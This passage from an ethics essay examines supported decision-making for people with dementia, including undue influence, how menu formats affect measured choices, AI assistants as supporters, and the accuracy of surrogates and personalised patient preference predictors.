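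This kind of influence can be good or bad. A supporter who describes an option that Alice hadn't heard of gives her a chance to want something new. A controlling carer might ask "Are you really sure?" whenever she tries to do something alone, and never when she accepts help. After several years she may lose the wish to be independent. The carer's belief that she prefers to rely on others would then be true, but only because the carer's questions had changed what she wanted.

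The same problem affects preference learning. Engineers usually judge a reward model by how well it predicts a person's choices, and the controlling carer would score very well by that measure. An assistant could wear down Alice's confidence by asking her to confirm some kinds of choice and not others, even if its objective doesn't reward influencing people. Skowron proposes using the rights in the Convention to judge the process as well as the result. For an assistant, this could mean checking which options it mentioned, which choices it questioned, and whether people made fewer decisions for themselves after using it for a year.

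### Support agreements in the United States

According to Paul, 18 US states and the District of Columbia had passed laws on supported decision-making by 2024. In *Decision-Making Supports and Cognitive Decline* (*Health Matrix*, 2025), Diller explains that these laws focus mainly on formal agreements in which a person names trusted supporters to help them obtain and process information and communicate a decision. The person can then make legally binding decisions and may avoid guardianship. If Alice names her sister as a supporter for financial matters, her sister can explain a loan to her, but Alice decides whether to take it. A power of attorney, by contrast, would allow her sister to sign for her.

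Diller argues that these agreements could help preserve the autonomy of people with dementia, but that they don't fully address cognitive decline, which calls for a broader range of support. For example, the help that Alice lists in the first year of her illness may be far too little by the fifth, when she may also have forgotten that the agreement exists. The Committee says one aim of support is to build people's skills so that they need less of it later. That aim suits a young man with a learning disability moving into his first flat much better than it suits someone with a progressive disease.

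Diller proposes a planning process, based on the person's values, that combines supported decision-making with advance directives. Alice could explain early on what matters to her and who should help, so that her supporters could rely on her explanation when she could no longer give one. Diller also recommends stronger services to divert people from guardianship.

### A spectrum of support in dementia

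Sinclair and colleagues interviewed 25 people with mild or moderate dementia and 32 relatives, in 36 interviews. Most of the people with dementia wanted to stay involved in decisions for as long as possible. One woman said she didn't mind if a decision went against her, as long as others recognised that she was still a person who could reflect on what she wanted. But an 87-year-old was relieved that her daughter had taken over many of her responsibilities. Another woman's hope was close to Dworkin's view: she wanted her guardians to follow "the real me, the undamaged me" if the disease changed how she talked.

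The researchers used these interviews to propose a spectrum of support. Soon after diagnosis, professionals would strengthen the person's existing relationships and offer help suited to their difficulties. Support would increase as the illness progressed. A representative would take over a decision only if nobody could work out the person's wishes, or if following them would create a manifest and unreasonable risk of harm. The representative would give most weight to whatever the person still seemed to want, while considering their earlier wishes and protecting their rights. This role would last for the shortest time possible, and someone independent would review it.

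A person's place on the spectrum can depend on the decision, so not everyone moves steadily from one end to the other. In the same week, a person might choose her clothes alone, plan a holiday with her husband and leave her tax return to him.

Sinclair and colleagues also reject "total support", in which a supporter makes a choice and the law treats it as the choice of a person who can't communicate any preference. They call this a legal fiction and warn that it could excuse supporters who overstep their role. Their proposal makes it clearer who is deciding, but it conflicts with the Committee's position because it would allow a representative to override a person's present wishes over a risk of harm.

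The interviews show what families want and already do, but not whether the spectrum approach works. The researchers also had difficulty recruiting people with dementia who had no close relationships, and who may need formal support most. Sinclair and colleagues cite an earlier review of Australian research that found mainly policy analysis and descriptive evaluations of pilot schemes, with little data on whether support was effective. For *Priorities for supported decision‐making with persons with dementia identified by lived experts* (2025), Sussman, Ma and colleagues held two focus groups, one with three people with dementia and one with eight relatives. Such groups can help researchers choose what to study, but they can't measure outcomes. Flynn cites growing evidence that alternatives to substitute decision-making are effective. For dementia, a more convincing test would randomly assign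 several hundred newly diagnosed people to trained support or ordinary care. Researchers could then compare how well people understood their decisions, how many ended up under guardianship, and how many felt pressured by others.

### Undue influence

The Committee recognises undue influence when a supporter's dealings with a person show signs of fear, aggression, threats, deception or manipulation. Pressure can also be much less visible, because worry about losing support can affect a person's choices even when nobody threatens them. One woman with dementia told Sinclair and colleagues that if she didn't more or less follow her supporters' suggestions, they might tell her to do as she liked and then leave.

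Paul notes that nobody has a systematic method for telling whether a supporter's advice is controlling, or whether the supporter has reported the decision correctly. Szmukler summarises an argument by the medical ethicists Matthé Scholten and Jakov Gather that the Committee's approach could make abuse harder to detect. If the law treats every decision as the patient's own, she is formally responsible for it, and a supporter who pushed her into it may not be.

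Several safeguards could help. Article 12 requires measures concerning legal capacity to be free of conflicts of interest and subject to regular independent review. The Committee adds that other people must be able to check who a supporter is and challenge what they do, and that the person being supported can end the arrangement at any time. But Alice can't end it if she doesn't notice the pressure, and if her supporter is her only regular visitor, other people may not notice it either.

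An independent visitor who sees her alone might notice. Many of the people Sinclair and colleagues interviewed were alarmed by the idea of an outsider helping with their decisions, particularly when a relative was in the room. Two men with dementia who were interviewed alone were more open to it and wanted an ombudsman to oversee supporters. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but their answers are a good reason to ask people about their supporters when the supporters aren't present.

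A visitor also shouldn't treat a bad decision as proof of pressure. The Committee says that protection must leave people free to take risks and make mistakes. If Alice lends money to a nephew who has never repaid anyone, she may be under his influence, or she may love him and expect to lose the money.

### Eight options in dense text or two with pictures

A person's ability to choose depends partly on the help they get, so an assistant that measures it without offering help can easily underestimate it. Suppose that Alice, now in a care home, scores fish pie at 2 and every other lunch at 0. When the menu is in dense text, her β is 0.25. When it has short descriptions and pictures, her β is 1. The same formula as before, extended to several options, gives the probability that she picks fish pie:

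| | Eight options | Two options, including fish pie |
|---|---|---|
| Dense text | 19% | 62% |
| Short descriptions and pictures | 51% | 88% |

Alice likes fish pie equally in all four cases. But if an assistant watches her choose from eight options in dense text and assumes β is 1, it will infer that she scores fish pie only half a point above the rest. If it already knows the gap is 2 points, it will infer that she chooses unreliably. Either estimate would be low largely because of the menu.

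The menu's format could also affect whether the assistant lets Alice decide. By the reasoning of the simple off-switch example, an assistant that is 75% sure which of two meals she prefers should overrule her when the menu is in dense text and defer to her when it has pictures. Changing the menu would be much better, and English law similarly expects assessors to try helping a person first.

An assistant should make it easier for a person to choose before drawing conclusions from the choice. It could ask Alice at the time of day when she is most alert, turn off the television, and offer pictures or read the options aloud. It should also record the conditions with her answer, so that it can treat a choice from a confusing menu as weak evidence about what she likes.

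Offering fewer options doesn't always help, because someone has to decide which ones to leave out. If the assistant picked two of the eight meals at random, it would include fish pie only a quarter of the time. She would get fish pie 22% of the time overall, hardly more often than with the original menu. If the assistant knew her well enough to include fish pie 80% of the time, she would get it 70% of the time.

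The assistant could also run a knockout tournament of all eight meals, showing Alice two pictures at a time. Fish pie would have to win three rounds, each with a probability of 88%, so she would get it 68% of the time. This does almost as well as the good shortlist, and nobody has to guess what she likes, but Alice has to answer seven questions before lunch, which she may find exhausting.

Whoever chooses the shortlist also has a lot of power. Suppose Alice can rank all eight meals and, when offered two, always picks the one she ranks higher. A supporter who knows her ranking can get her to choose any meal except her least favourite by pairing it with something she likes less. She would have made every choice herself, and a record of her choices would show no sign of pressure. A supporter could reduce this risk by always offering "something else" and varying which options appear.

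### AI tools as supporters

AI assistants can already do much of a supporter's preparatory work, such as turning a ten-page letter into five plain sentences. There is less evidence about what people with dementia want from such tools. Maddali, Dixon and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence Powered Interfaces*, analysed interviews with 17 people with mild to moderate dementia or cognitive impairment. Participants saw a storyboard about an AI system that detects when its user is having a "foggy" moment and simplifies the screen.

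Two women disagreed about what would make a screen simpler. One said that words sometimes became meaningless and that pictures would help her enormously. The other preferred written directions such as "touch here" because simplified pictures might all look the same to her. An assistant can't assume that two pictures are easier than eight lines of text for everyone, so it should try different formats with each person and see which works.

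Some participants also wanted the system to check with them before it changed the screen or called for help. One said that a warning would prepare him to change "into another mode". A sudden simplification could leave someone more confused, and an assistant that then measured their ability would be measuring the confusion it had caused.

The study was about a concept, and nobody used a working system. The participants were regular technology users with an average age of 62.5, so they weren't typical of people with dementia. Their ideas are useful for designing a tool, but the study didn't test whether it would help people make decisions that suit them better.

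Two of their examples show how easily help can turn into direction. One woman imagined an assistant that noticed she couldn't remember the name of a drink and suggested coffee, tea or squash. If she wanted hot chocolate, she might settle for tea, and the assistant would record that she likes tea. One man's wife had set his voice assistant, without his knowledge, to tell him to eat at noon. He was glad of it, because otherwise he would miss lunch. But a controlling relative could use the same feature to give someone instructions all day.

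An AI supporter might find the options, choose the shortlist, explain it, interpret a hesitant answer and place the order, tasks that several people would otherwise share. Small biases at each stage could add up to a decision that is mostly the AI's. Paul advises human supporters to help people express their decisions, not construct them. Skowron's fish example shows that the two are hard to separate, since even a helpful suggestion can create a preference.

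Alice could limit the assistant's influence by asking a person she trusts to review its suggestions from time to time, including the options it left out. The assistant should also record whether she made a choice or it guessed for her. If she points to the picture of fish pie, it can record that she chose it. If she looks at the pictures but doesn't respond, it may still have to order something for her, but it should record the choice as its own guess.

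## Predicting the wishes of someone who can no longer decide

An assistant's wrong guess about whether Alice would want a ventilator is much harder to put right than a wrong guess about what she wants for lunch. When a patient can't make such a decision and has left no instructions, others often have to rely on substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that this standard combines a factual question, about what the patient would decide now if she had capacity, with a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A computer program could try to predict the answer to the factual question.

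### What counts as the right answer

The evidence is whatever the patient has left behind, such as conversations her relatives remember, past medical decisions, emails, and her age and religion. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* why the right answer is usually impossible to observe. The patient may never have said what she thought about this decision, and she can no longer give a competent answer. If she dies or never recovers, she can't tell anyone whether the prediction was right. Even if she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before.

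It is also unclear which choice to predict. A woman who has refused every injection because she is terrified of needles might now need drugs through a drip. If asked, she would probably refuse. But Earp and colleagues, responding to the critic Schwan, want to identify the treatment that fits her deeper values, so they would disregard the phobia. This makes testing harder, because a test that compares predictions with people's own answers would count "refuse" as correct.

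### How well relatives predict

Because patients who have lost capacity can't say what they would want, researchers study people who still have it. They describe a hypothetical illness, ask the person which treatments they would want, and separately ask a surrogate, usually a relative, to guess the reply. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler published a systematic review of 16 such studies. Their later article, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), reports that the review covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life.

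According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, a review found that surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time. It found no significant difference in accuracy between surrogates chosen by patients and those assigned by law. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

Later figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71%. Half of the results fell between 64% and 75%, and the full range was 33% to 100%. It includes a study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, concludes from other research that neither formal planning nor informal conversation easily improves accuracy. A general talk about dying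 may not cover the particular treatment in the test.

These percentages can also make surrogates look more accurate than they are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports how 200 patient-surrogate pairs answered questions about hypothetical strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" for everyone would have been more accurate. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was only 0.18. For a question about joining one kind of clinical trial, it was −0.02.

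A surrogate can give a wrong answer without misreading the patient. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some errors arise because partners differ in how much risk they will accept. Other errors may arise because surrogates aren't trying to predict the patient's choice. The life-story study cites research in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

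### Predicting from similar people

A patient preference predictor would estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from those of people like her. The idea dates from 2007, and Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a detailed proposal in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in hypothetical illnesses. A statistical model would learn how the answers are related. Doctors could then enter a patient's characteristics and get the probability that she would want a given treatment.

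*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. If most young women with her background would refuse it, the model would predict that S would too. Critics object that such a prediction ignores her own reasons, and it will tend to be wrong for anyone with unusual views.

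Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first working version with machine learning. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland who had said whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than their partners did, and accuracy reached 70.6% on people whose data the researchers had held back from training.

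This is direct evidence that a program can predict better than partners, at least on one question asked of people who could still make their own decisions. But the value of a 70.6% success rate depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, predicting "yes" for everyone would be right 65% of the time, and knowing something about each person would have added less than 6 percentage points.

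### Predicting from a person's own words

Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised version, or P4, in their 2024 article. It would use a language model to predict a patient's wishes from material about that patient. Building and testing one would go roughly as follows:

1. With the person's permission, developers collect her emails, social media posts and health records. They can add her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, or to games that force her to trade one value against another. Relatives can supply more after she loses capacity.
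2. They fine-tune an existing language model on this material, which means training it further so that its outputs follow her patterns. They can give medical questionnaires more influence than shopping history by running the training over them more times.
3. Doctors or relatives ask the model which treatment she would want, how strongly, and with how much certainty. They can also ask how far she would want her family involved.
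4. Researchers compare its predictions with answers from people who still have capacity, and with the guesses of relatives and population models. They can also study people who are about to lose capacity, and ask them again if they recover.

Most of the evidence on language models comes from easier tasks. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, now an old model, on 50 synthetic patients based on the answers of real people who had had cancer. Each choice was between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with 70.5% accuracy. Given five, its accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance.

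In May 2026, the same group presented *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, which used 605 synthetic patients. Each patient chose six times between two donor kidneys that differed in waiting time and in how long they would work well or poorly. GPT-4 predicted one of each patient's choices from some of the others. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% with one example to 80.0% with five.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 how confident it was, which allows a rough check of calibration, meaning whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Average confidence was 75.6% with one example and about 79% with five, close to the actual success rates. But a model that reported 79% confidence every time would do equally well on this check, and its confidence scores wouldn't help a family tell which predictions to doubt.

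Neither study compared GPT-4 directly with relatives, because the synthetic patients had no relatives to ask. The researchers generated the kidney patients with a mixed-logit model, which is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model, so unlike real patients, they couldn't change their minds or lose the ability to choose.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), real respondents judged which of two patients should receive a kidney. Language models that saw 20 of a respondent's choices predicted the rest little or no better than models that saw none. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices reached 82% accuracy in one version of the task and 76% in another. Language models may therefore be poorly suited to data that consist of choices between set options rather than emails.

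In their 2026 article, Earp and colleagues are encouraged by a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people and built an AI simulation of each. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, for example, the simulations' accuracy would be 68%, not 85%. That is also the figure for surrogates in the 2006 review, although the questions were different.

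An early prototype of the P4 agreed with participants 86.7% of the time, according to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*. That result would be less impressive if participants had seen the prototype's suggestions before answering. Newer models will probably do better than GPT-4, but they can't infer a preference if the data contains no evidence of it. *Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that 18 years after the first proposal, no such predictor was in use in clinics.

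### How the cut-off date chooses a self

Earp and colleagues want their predictor to serve the values that patients "held when last autonomous". They also see an advantage in training data that could include the patient's last few weeks or months, since an advance directive may be many years old. These aims are compatible for someone injured in a car crash, but someone with dementia may have lost capacity before those last few months began.

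Suppose Alice is 80, has advanced dementia and develops pneumonia. Doctors diagnosed the dementia when she was 76. Her emails and messages from before the diagnosis contain 40 relevant statements, 36 of them against prolonging her life if she has dementia. Since the diagnosis, her carers have recorded 60 relevant remarks, and in 54 of them she seems to want to go on living. For simplicity, assume the model's prediction follows the share of statements on each side.

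| Training data | Statements against treatment | Predicted chance that she would refuse antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the diagnosis, at 76 | 36 of 40 | 90% |
| Up to today, at 80 | 42 of 100 | 42% |
| Up to today, with the earlier statements counted three times | 114 of 180 | 63% |

Moving the cut-off by four years changes the prediction from refusal to acceptance. The first model estimates what Alice wanted before her illness, and the second mixes this with what she wants now, so better engineering wouldn't remove the difference. Extra training on the earlier statements moves the prediction back towards refusal. This gives her earlier wishes more authority, though engineers might think of it as a technical adjustment. Discounting old data would give those wishes less authority.

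A cut-off at diagnosis may also be too early for someone who agrees with Dworkin. If Alice kept her capacity until she was 78 and came to accept her condition, the first model would miss her last competent view. The day she lost capacity would be a better cut-off, but capacity usually fades and fluctuates, so there may be no such day. Even with a late cut-off, the data may represent her present self poorly. People with dementia may write less and less, and without the carers' records nearly all the data would come from before the illness.

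Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, describes how the volume of data can hide a change of mind even in someone without dementia. In one example, a woman has spent most of her life in a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. She recently told a close friend that she has doubts, but she still repeats the old view to her family because she fears their judgment. Fine-tuning strips out dates and context, so the many older statements would probably outweigh the few recent ones.

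Marchegiani would rather have software search the patient's records and show her family the relevant statements word for word, with their dates and sources. The family can read any good evidence for themselves, and without good evidence a fluent prediction would only mislead them. Retrieval poses a serious privacy risk, since the family might discover an affair or a friend's secret. But it suits a patient like Alice better than a single percentage, because her family could see that she said one thing at 75 and another at 79, and would know that they were choosing between the two statements.

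### Whether a prediction can respect someone's autonomy

The bioethicist Annoni objects that even a perfect prediction wouldn't respect a patient's autonomy, because she never made the decision. Dworkin made a similar point about substituted judgment. Earp and colleagues reply that critics shouldn't hold software to a higher standard than relatives. If a daughter correctly reports that her father wouldn't want treatment in a coma with little chance of recovery, doctors take her report seriously even if she can't explain his reasons. This is a good reply to anyone who trusts relatives' predictions, but it doesn't show that a prediction from software or a relative has the authority of a patient's own decision. The moral half of substituted judgment still needs its own defence.

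A second worry is that all these accuracy figures rely on hypothetical questions, and people may answer differently once they are ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* distinguishes predicting a patient's preferences about a future illness from predicting the preferences of the future person who has it, and adds that surrogates face the same difficulty. Earp and colleagues similarly argue that we should compare the available methods with each other, not with certainty. That is a reasonable way to rank them, but they could all be wrong in the same direction. If healthy people underestimate how bearable life on a ventilator is, a model that reproduces their answers perfectly will recommend withholding ventilators from people who would want them.

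### Families who defer and patients who want them to decide

Relatives may defer to a prediction too easily. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the case of a family whose understanding of their mother conflicts with a model's prediction. Because courts prefer substituted judgment, her doctors might feel bound by the prediction even if it was only meant to inform them. Earp and colleagues suggest making the tool optional, counselling families about its limits and showing how uncertain its predictions are.

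Deferring to a model would be a mistake at present levels of accuracy. Suppose a daughter is right 68% of the time and a model 71% on a yes-or-no decision, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, they are right about 84% of the time. When they disagree, the model is right only about 54% of the time. The model is therefore useful mainly for confirming what she already thinks or prompting her to re-examine her reasons, and it gives her almost no grounds for abandoning them.

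Some patients also care more about who decides than about accuracy. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that 21.8% of patients still prioritized their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. If Alice wants her sister to decide even at the risk of a mistake, following a more accurate program would override one of her wishes to satisfy another. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of predictors, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how to make the decision. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they decided according to the patient's best interests.

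The simplest way to find out whom a patient wants to make her decisions is to ask her while she has capacity. The ethicist Mertes objects that anyone who can answer detailed questions for a predictor could write an advance directive instead. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigning have persuaded too few people to write one. Ballantyne and Style suggest using the predictor to draft a directive, which the person then corrects and approves. Alice could strike out whatever the model got wrong, and the document she signed would record her own decision. Her corrections would also test the model, because she could still say what the right answers were.
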